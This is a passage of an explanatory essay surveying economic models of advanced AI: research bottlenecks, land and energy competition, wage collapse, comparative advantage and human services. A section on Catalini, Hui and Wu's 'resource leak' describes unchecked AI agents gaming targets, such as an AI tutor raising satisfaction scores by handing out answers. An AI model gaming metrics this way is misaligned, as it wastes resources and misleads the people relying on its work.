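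Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence on compute mixed. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion in AI progress. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AIs might get better at this. Training runs, which can take three months or more, could be another limit. If every new generation of AI needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, however fast the AIs worked. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

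Chan and his co-authors were more optimistic about diminishing returns. They use a quantity, r, that compares the growth in research effort from better AI with the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Once AIs do all the research, progress slows if r is below one and accelerates if it is above one. Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. This projection therefore leaves out the limits in dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise models only whether AIs can replace human researchers' thinking, and leaves out experimental compute as a possible bottleneck.

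Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback is now. They measured AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models on a common scale. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each one-point increase made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual figure at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising, so they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimates are rough, but they suggest that as of September 2026 AI progress still depended on adding more chips, data and human effort.

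### Which delays would give way

People who expect AIs to pull ahead reply that fast AIs would also work on shortening the slow steps, for example by simulating experiments instead of running them. Engineers can test a bridge design on a computer because they know the equations that govern steel and concrete. But nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to replace a drug trial, and learning to do so would take many experiments on living things.

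AIs could also run experiments in parallel that people would run one after another. Suppose a chemist improves a compound in three rounds, testing ten variants in each and keeping the best. At a month per round, this takes 30 experiments and three months. An automated laboratory could test all 1,000 combinations in one month. The project would finish in a third of the time but need 33 times as many experiments, so this works best where experiments are cheap. A thousand drugs could also go through trials at the same time. The first would arrive no earlier, but many more would arrive with it. If each trial needed 3,000 patients, though, the trials would need three million in total. The queue of ideas waiting to be tested may already be growing. In a 2026 survey by Google and MIT researchers, more scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk.

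Better equipment can remove a delay that once looked permanent. The first sequence of a human genome took an international project thirteen years, and a machine can now produce one in a day. Physics sets a minimum time for a particular method, but a different method may have a much shorter minimum.

Finally, AIs could work wherever the rules are loosest. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: three for design and analysis, one for laboratory and animal tests, five for trials in people, and one for a regulator's review. AIs that think 100 times faster would cut design and analysis to eleven days, and the total to about seven years. If another country dropped the review and shortened the trials to three years by letting their stages overlap, the drug would take about four years there. The first country would then be under pressure to relax its own rules if it wanted to keep its drug industry.

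Competition can't shorten those last four years in the same way, because they consist of waiting for animals and patients to respond. A country that skips the wait sells a drug without knowing whether it works. Delays that people have chosen can end when a rival drops them, but even these can last. If the first country refuses to accept trials from the second, a company that wants to sell in the first must still follow its rules. Governments may also keep a safeguard because voters value it, or agree with rivals that they will all keep it.

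Some activities, such as writing software, trading shares and breaking into computer networks, have few slow steps, so AIs could pull ahead in them years before they transformed medicine or construction. Chan and colleagues warn that this difference could favour attackers. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

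## The case that people would be priced out of energy and land

People need land and energy to stay alive, so a shortage of either would hurt them directly, whereas slow experiments and slow permits would hold AIs back without doing people much harm. The argument that AIs would price people out requires only that AIs are cheap to copy and that they or their owners can pay more for a field or a power supply than most people can. It applies even if the AIs are not hostile or especially fast.

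### Korinek's two populations

Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as investments. Korinek's 2018 model of two populations drops that distinction, so a family's groceries and a data centre's replacement chips have the same role. The model doesn't require machines to want anything, because it only tracks what they use up and how their numbers change.

Both populations work in a single economy, whose output is:

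Y = T^a × (Ah × Lh + Am × Lm)^(1 − a)

T is the quantity of a fixed factor such as land or energy. Lh and Lm are the numbers of humans and machines, and Ah and Am are the amounts of work that one human and one machine can do. The exponent a is the share of output that goes to the owners of the fixed factor as rent, and workers get the rest. As in Hanson's growth model, total labour is the sum of human and machine labour. Each population holds steady when its members get exactly their subsistence cost, which is sh for a human and sm for a machine. It grows if they get more and shrinks if they get less.

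People who own all the land gain from adding machines if:

(1 − a) × Am/sm > Ah/sh

Am/sm is the work a machine does per unit of upkeep. For a machine to be worth having, this ratio has to exceed the human one by a margin, because a machine adds labour but no land. Before there are any machines, the human population grows until output per person just covers one person's upkeep. An extra worker on the same land adds only 1 − a of that average output. If a is one half, a machine that works as well as a person therefore adds more than it uses only if it needs less than half as much upkeep.

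### Why ownership decides the outcome

Suppose a is one half, T, Ah and Am all equal 1, and a person needs 1 unit of output to live while a machine needs 0.1. Output is then the square root of L, the total number of workers, and an extra worker adds 1/(2√L). Without machines, the population settles at 1, which could stand for a billion people. Each person gets half their income from wages and half from land rent.

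If people own everything, they add machines until one more would produce only enough to cover its own upkeep of 0.1 units. That happens at 25 workers and an output of 5 units. About 22 of the workers are machines, which use 2.2 units, and the remaining 2.8 units support 2.8 humans. That is nearly three times as many people as before, although a human's wage has fallen to 0.1 units, the same as a machine's, and rent covers the other nine tenths of what each person needs.

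If machines own everything, they collect rent as well as wages, and they multiply until 100 of them share an output of 10. A person looking for work in that economy would earn 0.05, a twentieth of what a person needs to survive.

The same arithmetic covers shared ownership:

| Who owns the land | Humans | Machines | Output | A human's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before there are machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
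| People own all of it | 2.8 | 22 | 5 | 0.10 |
| People own half | 2.0 | 56 | 7.6 | 0.07 |
| People own 21% | 1 | 80 | 9 | 0.06 |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.05 |

In the last four rows, the machines are equally productive and need the same upkeep, and only the ownership of the land differs. If people kept about a fifth of the land, they could be as numerous as they were before machines arrived, but if they owned none, they would die out. More productive machines would widen this gap. If each machine did ten times as much work for the same upkeep, the human population would rise from 2.8 to about 25 where people owned everything, and a human's wage would fall from 0.05 to 0.005 where machines owned everything.

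Output is highest in the bottom row, which has no people, so rapid growth in such an economy wouldn't mean that people were doing well. Korinek calls it a fallacy to think that production would collapse without human customers. The machines in that row produce chips, power and everything else they need for one another.

### When people would survive

Korinek then let the machines' productivity keep growing. In the long run, human wages and human numbers both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

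- AIs have no property rights, so people collect all the rent.
- AIs have no use for the fixed factors that go into people's food and other goods.
- AIs can't do without human labour for something that they need themselves.

The condition on property looks stricter than the worked example, where a fifth of the land was enough, but people would have to keep that fifth. Korinek and Stiglitz expected them to be tempted to sell, because AIs might be more patient and could earn more from the land, and so could offer a higher price. A family that sold its field to an AI could live well for a generation, but its grandchildren would have only their wages.

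The condition on fixed factors could hold in part. Solar panels work in deserts where wheat doesn't grow, so an AI that ran on desert sunlight wouldn't compete with farmers for land. The condition would fail once the deserts were full of panels, or if AIs' owners wanted sites near cities.

A newer model supports the condition on human labour. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) assume that failures sometimes affect many copies of an AI at once, for example through a fault in shared software. If the AIs can't recover without people, they become more vulnerable as the human population shrinks. Later failures then reduce the number of AIs, which reduces the harm they do to people. Under these assumptions, the AIs can't drive the human population to zero.

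That protection disappears if AIs can restore themselves and grow quickly enough without help. Lo and Zhao simulated this case 1,000 times from the same starting point, and people reached a path of lasting growth within ten generations in 52% of the runs. In one run they describe in detail, five early failures happened by chance and held the AIs back long enough for people to grow. In the other, the AIs had only one failure, which didn't give people enough time. The 52% isn't a forecast, because it depends on numbers that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration, but the result suggests that an early period of dependence on human technicians could matter a great deal later.

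### From cheap goods to expensive land

Korinek and Stiglitz described how people might get from today's economy to the bottom of that table. At first, AIs compete mainly for things that people have little use for, such as silicon. People gain from trading with such productive partners, so the process looks like an ordinary rise in productivity. People who have scarce things that AIs need, such as patents or programming skills, do especially well, while those whose skills AIs can match begin to lose income.

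As AIs become more numerous, they bid up the price of land and energy. Their advantage over people grows over time, because making new AIs from energy and silicon gets more efficient every year, while raising a new person takes about as much food and shelter as before. Korinek and Stiglitz cited the rule that a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years or so. At that rate, the hardware for a given AI gets 32 times cheaper in a decade.

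Korinek (2024) suggested in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. People who live on wages would then be able to afford less energy, food and housing for the same work.

In the last stage the human population falls. Korinek and Stiglitz thought this would happen without a famine, as more and more people decided that they couldn't afford the children they wanted, with the space and education they hoped to give them. Suppose every couple that would have had two children can pay for a home with room for only one. Each generation is then half as large as the one before it, and after five generations the population is down to about 3% of its starting size. It would be hard to tell when this stage had begun, because birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to replace the population, for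 reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

A decade of rising pay early on would be weak evidence that pay would keep rising. In Hanson's growth model, computers at first take only the few jobs where they have the largest advantage, and human wages rise as computers improve. Wages can start to fall only later, when computers do most jobs.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a much harsher scenario, in which farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels to power machines. Farmers give up in one region after another, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years.

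Suppose a hectare of wheat brings in $2,000 a year and feeds thirty people, and the farmer spends $1,000 on seed, fuel and labour. That leaves up to $1,000 for rent. If a solar company can pay $10,000 for the same hectare, the farmer can match the offer only if the wheat sells for $11,000, five and a half times as much as before. Each of the thirty people would then pay about $370 a year for grain instead of $67. A family in a rich country could afford that, but someone living on $500 a year could not. So more expensive land isn't enough by itself to make most people go hungry. Their incomes would have to fall as well, so the argument also depends on there being a reason to expect low wages.

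### Barnett's argument from decreasing returns

Matthew Barnett gave such a reason in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He considered an economy where AIs can do every job and output depends on labour, technology, and capital such as factories and railways.

In the short run, AIs might multiply much faster than the capital they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and slow permitting. If many new workers had to share the same railways and factories, each would add little output, and wages would fall. But AIs could also build factories and invent better ones, so Barnett thought it plausible that wages would hold up or even rise for many years.

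He was more pessimistic about the long run. Duplicating all the world's workers, machines and land would double output and leave wages the same, but nobody can duplicate the land. Doubling only the workers and machines less than doubles output, which economists call decreasing returns to scale, and each worker then adds less than before.

Technological progress can offset the downward pressure that more AIs put on wages, but only while it continues. Barnett pointed out that productivity growth of just 1% a year, kept up for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He concluded that innovation must eventually slow. After that, adding more AIs would lower wages until a worker earned only enough to cover the upkeep of the cheapest available worker, human or AI. If AIs used less energy than people for the same work,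 that wage would be too low to feed a person.

Barnett guessed that human wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He didn't derive these odds from the model, so they are best read as one informed person's judgement. He stressed that he was writing about wages, not welfare, because people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) went further and predicted that wages would collapse while living standards rose sharply. They wrote this for a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in predicting that living standards will rise.

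### Losing resources without losing ownership

In Korinek's model, people are safe as long as they own everything. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a way for people to lose resources even then. They expect companies to use AI agents for far more work than anybody can check. Some of the unchecked work will meet its targets without giving people what they wanted. For example, an AI tutor might raise its students' satisfaction scores by giving them the answers. It would then use chips and electricity without teaching the students anything.

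Catalini and his co-authors call this a resource leak and define it as:

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

L is the amount of AI work, s is the share of it that people can check, and τ measures how closely the AIs' aims match what people want, with 1 as a perfect match. The leak, X, comes out of the same output, Y, that is used for human consumption and new investment. Each period, the capital stock, K, changes by Y − C − X − δK, where C is human consumption and δK is wear and tear.

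Suppose AIs do 1,000 units of work, people check 600 of them, and τ is 0.9. The leak is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 units. If the AIs' work grows to 10,000 units and people can still check only 600, the leak grows to 0.1 × 0.94 × 10,000, or 940 units, which is more than twenty times as much waste. Measured output could boom while this waste builds up. Catalini and colleagues expect the damage to surface suddenly, when an unusual event makes many unchecked systems fail together. They see a small precedent in the Flash Crash of 2010, when a large sale set off trading algorithms and the American stock market ran short of buyers within minutes.

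The leak stays small if people's ability to check AI work grows along with the work, or if the AIs' aims match theirs closely enough that the unchecked work doesn't matter. Whether a large leak would be a disaster depends on how much weight the model gives to the AIs' own consumption. On what Catalini and colleagues call the parasite view, that consumption counts for nothing, so the leak is pure waste. On the successor view, AIs are humanity's descendants and the leak is their inheritance, so human consumption could fall to zero without reducing total welfare if the AIs gained enough.

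The equation probably overstates the danger, because it subtracts one unit from the output available to people for each unit of misdirected AI work. A useless report that uses ten cents of electricity leaves people with only slightly less. But the loss would be large if unchecked AIs controlled something expensive, such as a power company's investment budget. Catalini and colleagues therefore add to Korinek's point about ownership, because people who own a resource but can't tell what AIs are doing with it may benefit little from it.

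### Whether land and energy would really be scarce

The worked example gives half of all output to the owners of the fixed factor. Owners of land and other natural resources get far less than that today, and the result depends heavily on their share. In Barnett's model, if the share is c, multiplying both workers and machines by n multiplies the wage by n^(−c). With a share of one half, a 400-fold expansion cuts the wage to a twentieth of its original level. With a share of one tenth, the same expansion cuts it by about 45%, and an 80% improvement in technology would offset the loss. At that share, cutting the wage to a twentieth would take about a ten-trillionfold expansion.

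The share might not stay at a tenth. If AIs can't easily make do with less land or energy (an elasticity of substitution below one), the owners of the scarce input collect a growing share of the total as everything else becomes plentiful. Wages would then fall much sooner than these figures suggest.

Energy could also become far more abundant before any physical limit applied. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, or about 0.01% of the 174,000 trillion that the earth receives from the sun. Korinek and Stiglitz's estimate of 0.1% is about ten times too high. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take about 300 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches the earth. If AIs pushed growth to 30% a year, it would take about 35 years, and crops would lose sunlight before then.

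Korinek and Stiglitz themselves considered it possible that AIs would remove one limit after another and eventually collect energy from beyond the earth. In 2024, Korinek listed land, raw materials and "perhaps" energy among the inputs that people can't reproduce. Land seems more likely than energy to stay scarce, at least for people, since they can't move to orbit as easily as a data centre could.

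Even a temporary shortage can do harm. If a company can fill a building with AI chips in a year but a new power line takes ten, households and data centres have to compete for the existing supply until the line is built. Untapped solar energy in the Sahara wouldn't help people who couldn't afford heating during those years.

It is just as hard to say when innovation will reach its limits. If the laws of physics allow productivity to rise another millionfold, getting there would take nearly 1,400 years at 1% growth a year, but only a little over fifty at 30%. The faster AIs improve technology, the sooner they reach the point where, on Barnett's argument, growth in their numbers starts to lower human wages. The economy would be vastly richer by then, so the people in danger would mainly be those who owned nothing and received nothing from anyone else.

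### What could stop AI workers from multiplying

Over the last two centuries, people in richer countries have escaped Malthus's cycle partly by having smaller families, and have kept much of the gain in income. In the worked example, if people owned everything and kept their population at 1, they would run 24 machines and have 2.6 units each to live on, instead of only the 1 unit they need to survive.

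But smaller human families don't limit the number of AIs, because the AIs' owners decide how many to run. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), if AIs fully replace labour, adding more of them lowers both the human wage and what each AI earns. As with Hanson's ems, competing owners would have little reason to stop copying AIs until each one earned only enough to cover its running costs.

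AIs that could decide for themselves whether to make copies might show more restraint, but Hanson argued in his 1994 essay on copied human minds that this wouldn't help unless nearly all of them did. A few contract lawyers willing to copy themselves would be enough to bring down the pay of all the others, and most contract lawyers could then be copies of a single person. Hanson suspected that small human families were temporary, because people who want many children leave more descendants. That change would take many generations among humans, but it might take very little time among minds that factories can copy.

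Several things could still keep AI wages above the bare minimum. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job must cover the hardware, a share of the training, and whatever extra it takes to get two trained minds to compete for the work. Suppose training an AI for a particular job costs $1 billion. Spread over a million copies that each work 5,000 hours, the training adds 20 cents an hour to the wage. If the world needs only a thousand copies, it adds $200 an hour, and a human specialist could compete comfortably. Humans might therefore keep unusual jobs longer than common ones, although a developer that trains one model for thousands of jobs can spread the cost over far more hours of work.

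A lack of competition would also slow the copying. Suppose that in the worked example a single company controlled all the machines, other people owned the land, and the human population stayed at 1. The company would stop at about seven machines, because each extra one would lower what it could charge for the others. Competing owners would run 24. The human wage would be about 0.18 under the single company, compared with 0.1 under competition, but that is still less than a fifth of what a person needs.

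Governments could limit the copying of digital minds by law. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think societies would quickly restrict this, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to support each child or issuing a fixed number of permits. They suggest similar rules could apply to digital minds.

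Without such rules, even a generous government could run out of money. Suppose it shares $1 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, who get $10,000 each. If ten billion digital minds gain the same right, everyone's share falls to about $99. A person could not live on that, though it might be plenty for a digital mind. The problem arises only if the law gives AIs a claim to public money, which no country does now.

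Limits on copying AIs might be easier to enforce than limits on births, since only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide. A country that set a limit alone would risk losing business to others that didn't, and the extra AIs abroad would still compete with its people for food and fuel sold on world markets.

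## The case that people would go on earning a living

If AIs multiply until each one earns only its running costs, people who do the same work will earn no more than that. Economists who expect people to keep earning a living usually question whether AIs could become so plentiful. Every AI needs compute, which is limited at any given time, and an hour of compute used for one job can't be used for another.

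### Comparative advantage while compute is scarce

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith accepted that AI may someday be better than people at every task, but still thought that most people could have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. He compared AI to a venture capitalist who employs a secretary despite being the faster typist, because typing would take time away from making deals.

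In Smith's main example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Suppose the $1,000 consists of five appointments worth $200 each. Engineering firms will pay up to $2,000 to rent the compute for an hour, so an AI appointment costs $400, twice what it is worth to the patient. Patients go to the human doctor instead, and she can charge them up to $200.

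Now suppose only the rent changes. Companies have installed so many chips that AIs are already doing all the lucrative engineering, and the next engineering job is worth $10 an hour. An AI appointment then costs $2, and the human doctor can't charge more than that. Trading with her is still worthwhile, because each patient she sees frees $2 worth of compute for engineering. But she earns $16 in an eight-hour day, and she can't live on that if food and shelter cost her $20 a day.

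*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone else.

Smith replies to people who expect very cheap compute that a world with far more AI would also be far richer and would keep finding more valuable things for AI to do, so the rent on compute would rise. For most of the history of computing, that rent has fallen. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, offered a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, in which the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it. But Patel pointed out that an H100 chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. Smarter models had made each hour of compute more useful. That supports Smith, though three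 years of high rents are weak evidence of what will happen once chip factories have had decades to catch up.

Smith also expected a rich society to pay people generously. If income per person reached $10 million, he wrote, nobody well off would hesitate to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But rich people don't usually pay $2,000 for something they can get for $2, so they would do this only if compute were still expensive or if they wanted the doctor to be human.

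Even if the rent recovered after a fall, the fall could do lasting damage. Smith imagined AIs taking over medicine for ten years and then moving on to more valuable work. By then the medical schools would have declined, and few people would know how to practice medicine.

### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, there are 40% fewer horses in the world than in 1890, and 90% fewer in Europe. Smith attributes the decline to horses' need for stables on city land and people to look after them. Once motor vehicles arrived, that land and labor were worth more in other uses than the work a horse could do. Feed had become cheaper, so it was not the cause.

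The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied that engines beat horses by about the same factor at everything horses did, which left horses with nothing to specialise in. AI's lead over people is much more uneven. An AI might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists. People can also learn to use new machines, as farmers did with tractors. They also own the AIs and will spend some of the income on things other people make. Tabarrok added that low-skilled workers have spent three centuries competing with a growing number of people who were better than them at everything, and their pay rose.

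Critics answered that a company can start a new AI worker in minutes, while raising and educating a person takes about twenty years. Suppose Tabarrok's uneven AI costs $1 an hour to run and does two hours of an economist's work in that time. If companies can run as many copies as they like, a human economist can't earn more than 50 cents an hour. The AI's enormous lead in programming helps her only if AIs are so scarce that programming uses them all up. The speed of adding AI workers also weakens the historical comparison, because the world's population took about three centuries to grow more than tenfold, which gave investment and technology time to keep pace. Tabarrok accepted that people could produce more and still earn less if what they make became so abundant that prices fell further than output rose.

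People might also be hard to fit into work that companies have organised around AIs. A motorway operator would turn away a carter who offered to haul goods for nothing, because his horse would slow down the lorries. Trammell similarly told Patel that a firm might not want a person to do even a tenth of a job if she slowed or worsened the other nine tenths. Her wage could then be zero even though, in theory, she had a comparative advantage.

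### When compute sets the wage

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) worked out what wages would be if AI could do every task and compute kept growing without limit. Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. If the economy keeps growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure or doing science, the price of that work rises without limit. The amount of supplementary work, such as crafts, literature or hospitality, can stay the same forever while the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds.

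In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is:

X = L + Q/α

L is the number of people doing the work, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. For physical work, compute also includes the energy to run machines.

Suppose only people repair power lines, while the rest of the economy doubles every few years. The number of line workers stays about the same, so a shortage of repairs limits growth elsewhere and their pay climbs. Eventually their labor costs more than the compute that could do the same repairs, and firms start to automate the work. The same happens to all bottleneck work, which the rest of the economy needs in order to grow. Supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on, may never become expensive enough to be worth automating, so people may keep some of it permanently.

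This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that people and AIs should each specialise. Restrepo replies that two trading partners may not both specialise completely when one is much larger. Luxembourg couldn't make enough shoes for a trading partner the size of China, so the larger country would have to make shoes as well, and its costs would then set their price.

Once compute does some of every kind of bottleneck work, a line worker who turns up in the morning frees α units of compute for other jobs. He therefore adds exactly as much to output as α more units of compute would. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes a simple sum:

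Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace every human worker, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Before full automation, people and machines multiply each other's output, since a lorry delivers nothing without a driver. Afterwards, lorries can drive themselves, so a human driver only adds the output of one more lorry. Any supplementary work that people still do also adds to total output, but always by less than the compute needed to replace them would produce.

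The line worker's wage is A × α, so if replacing him for a day takes 100 units of compute and each unit produces $2 of goods, he earns $200 a day. A potter could earn less than it would cost to replace her. If replacing her would take $150 of compute a day, but there are so many potters that a day's pots sell for $90, nobody will spend $150 to save $90. She keeps her job and earns $90 a day. If her pay rose above $150, somebody would automate her work.

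Wages therefore stop growing while output continues to grow with compute. The labour share can be at most H/(Q + H). If the economy has ten times as much compute as it would take to replace everyone, workers get at most 9% of income, and if it has a thousand times as much, at most 0.1%. The line worker still earns his $200 a day, but his share is tiny because the economy has become so large.

Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay would be at least as high as it was before AI could do any of the work. Suppose a typical mix of workers moved to a town that banned AI, where they produced everything in the old way and earned the old wages. If the AI economy paid them less, the town would be a more productive use of their time, and competition would already have created such towns. Individual workers could still lose income. A line worker who earned $400 while nobody could automate his job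 would see his pay drop to $200 once somebody could. Restrepo expects such drops to be gradual if compute is scarce, and sudden if plenty of compute is already available when the right software arrives.

In their published *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) called the benefit to workers much less certain. Restrepo's guarantee is relative to an economy with no automation. Today's workers already gain from partial automation, so full automation could leave them worse off than they are now but still better off than in that economy. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Thompson and his co-authors also questioned whether workers would still receive their marginal product if AI companies' shareholders gained overwhelming political power.

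They also doubted that compute would keep growing so fast. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If growth slows, people whose jobs would take a lot of compute to automate could keep their higher pay for longer.

### A race between automation and investment

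Wages could do much better than this if some tasks always needed a person. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation they require and assume that machines move up the ranking over time. If there is a hardest human task, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse to what it costs to have a machine do the same work. Wages can rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain.

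However, wages can collapse long before machines can do every task. Suppose all the machines together can do ten times as much work as all the people. People remain scarce until machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, or about 91%. After that, there are too many people for the tasks that only they can do, and some have to take jobs that machines could do, for no more than a machine would cost. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this ratio, total wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

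More machines push that threshold up. With a hundred times as much machine work as human work, people stay scarce until 99% of tasks are open to machines. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and investment, which makes people scarce relative to machines. The values that Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations give these results for an economy that never runs out of human tasks:

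| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that only people can do | Long-run growth of wages per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | Wages collapse and stay flat |

The top row resembles the past century. Faster automation at first raises wages more quickly, because people work with ever more machines, but beyond 9% a year, investment can't keep up. The thresholds depend on how productive we assume the machines are, so the table's overall pattern is more useful than its exact numbers.

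The pace of automation also affects wages. In a scenario where machines learn to do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In another, machines automate many tasks quickly but take much longer to learn the harder ones. Wages collapse there too, but start growing again around the ninth year as investment catches up. A person who lost her job early on would have to get by for most of a decade before wages began to recover.

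### Work that people want a person to do

A society could also reserve some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even when machines were able to do everything. In their simulation, a government that holds automation to the pace best for wages eventually gives up almost all of its potential output. They also doubt that nostalgic jobs would last, because human judges would be hard to defend if AI judges were clearly fairer, and a robot priest might pass for a human one.

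Customers might keep people employed without any help from the law. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. Imas begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and ran its cafés with fewer staff, then decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas. However, the company also promised, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), to expand its use of AI wherever that helps staff with their craft and their connection with customers.

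Imas's broader evidence is how spending changes as people get richer. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% today, as cheaper food left people with more to spend on other things. According to research he cites, rising incomes account for over three quarters of such shifts, rather than changing prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI made everyone richer, spending on such services could grow faster than spending on goods.

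In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A human-made print was worth 44% more to them when it was the only copy rather than one of many, but an AI-made print was worth only 21% more. This suggests that people think of AI's work as something anyone could reproduce. Art is a favourable case, however, because buyers already care who made it.

Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Until recently machines couldn't do most of these jobs, so it is unclear how many depend on customers preferring a person. Imas told Patel that nobody has measured what customers would pay to keep a person in each job. Thompson and his co-authors consider sport a clear case of work that people want humans to do, because human struggle is the point of it. Restrepo is more sceptical about medicine, and asks whether parents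 would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

Trammell accepts that some services are "human-intrinsic". His Forethought essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where the audience is paying partly for human performers. But he doubts that such services will take up much of the economy. In the interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian centuries ago trying to predict how people would spend their money after widespread automation. The Mongolian might have reasoned that people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted, and would spend the rest on singers. Instead, people invented countless new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects AI to speed up the invention of machine-made goods. Imas replied that he was making a narrower claim, that the labour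 share may well fall but human services will remain a substantial part of the economy.

Even if Trammell is right about the share, workers would not necessarily become poorer. If output grows a hundredfold while the share of spending on human services falls from 50% to 2%, the people who provide those services still receive four times as much in total.

But they need customers with money. A barista can buy concert tickets from a singer who buys her coffee, but both must also buy food and electricity. If machines produce these, the money goes to the machines' owners, and it comes back only if the owners spend it on things like coffee and concerts. Patel noted that the richest people today spend little of their wealth on such things and leave most of it invested.

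### When a wage would still buy food

In Restrepo's model, the average worker never becomes poorer, but Barnett estimated a 2 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within a century. Both assume that AI can do every job. They reach different conclusions mainly because the economy depends on land in Barnett's analysis but not in Restrepo's.

If compute and labour are the only scarce inputs, the average worker loses nothing when software improves equally at every kind of work. Suppose better software halves the compute needed for each job. Replacing the line worker then takes 50 units of compute instead of 100, but each unit produces $4 of goods instead of $2, so he still earns $200. If software improved only at his job, replacing him would take 50 units worth little more than $2 each, and his pay would fall to a little over $100.

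Once land matters, the line worker's pay falls as compute grows, and the things he buys become more expensive. Suppose he spends $50 of his $200 on food and housing, and their cost doubles every ten years because the owners of AIs bid up the price of land. After twenty years, food and housing would take his whole wage even if his pay hadn't fallen. Moving to a town without AI wouldn't help, because the town would have to outbid the same owners for its fields. Restrepo concedes this, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, though that would mainly benefit people who own land.

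Korinek and Suh found that even a modest role for a fixed factor changes the outcome. When they gave it 10% of output in their slowest scenario, where the share of human-only tasks falls by 1% a year, wages peaked after about ten years. After 25 years, people were no longer scarcer than machines.

If competing owners kept adding AIs until each one earned only its upkeep, a worker could live on his wage only if replacing him took more land and energy than providing his food and shelter. The pessimistic case therefore requires both that people's necessities depend on something scarce that AIs also use and that the cost of replacing a person keep falling until it is below the cost of keeping one alive. People could go on living on their wages if either condition failed.

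Smith accepts that competition for energy could defeat his argument. He gives two precedents in which markets sent resources to distant buyers while local people went short. Farms take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households with too little, and cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s. But he thinks chips may run short before energy does, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

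When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith said it could be read as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. Such a limit would keep compute scarce and so protect the human doctor's income. But her patients would go on paying up to $200 for an appointment that an AI could have provided for $2.

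## The case that people would live from what they own

If wages fell too low to live on, people could still live as pensioners do now, on income from property or government payments. Their income would then depend on who owns the AIs, the chips and the land, and whether those owners can keep them.

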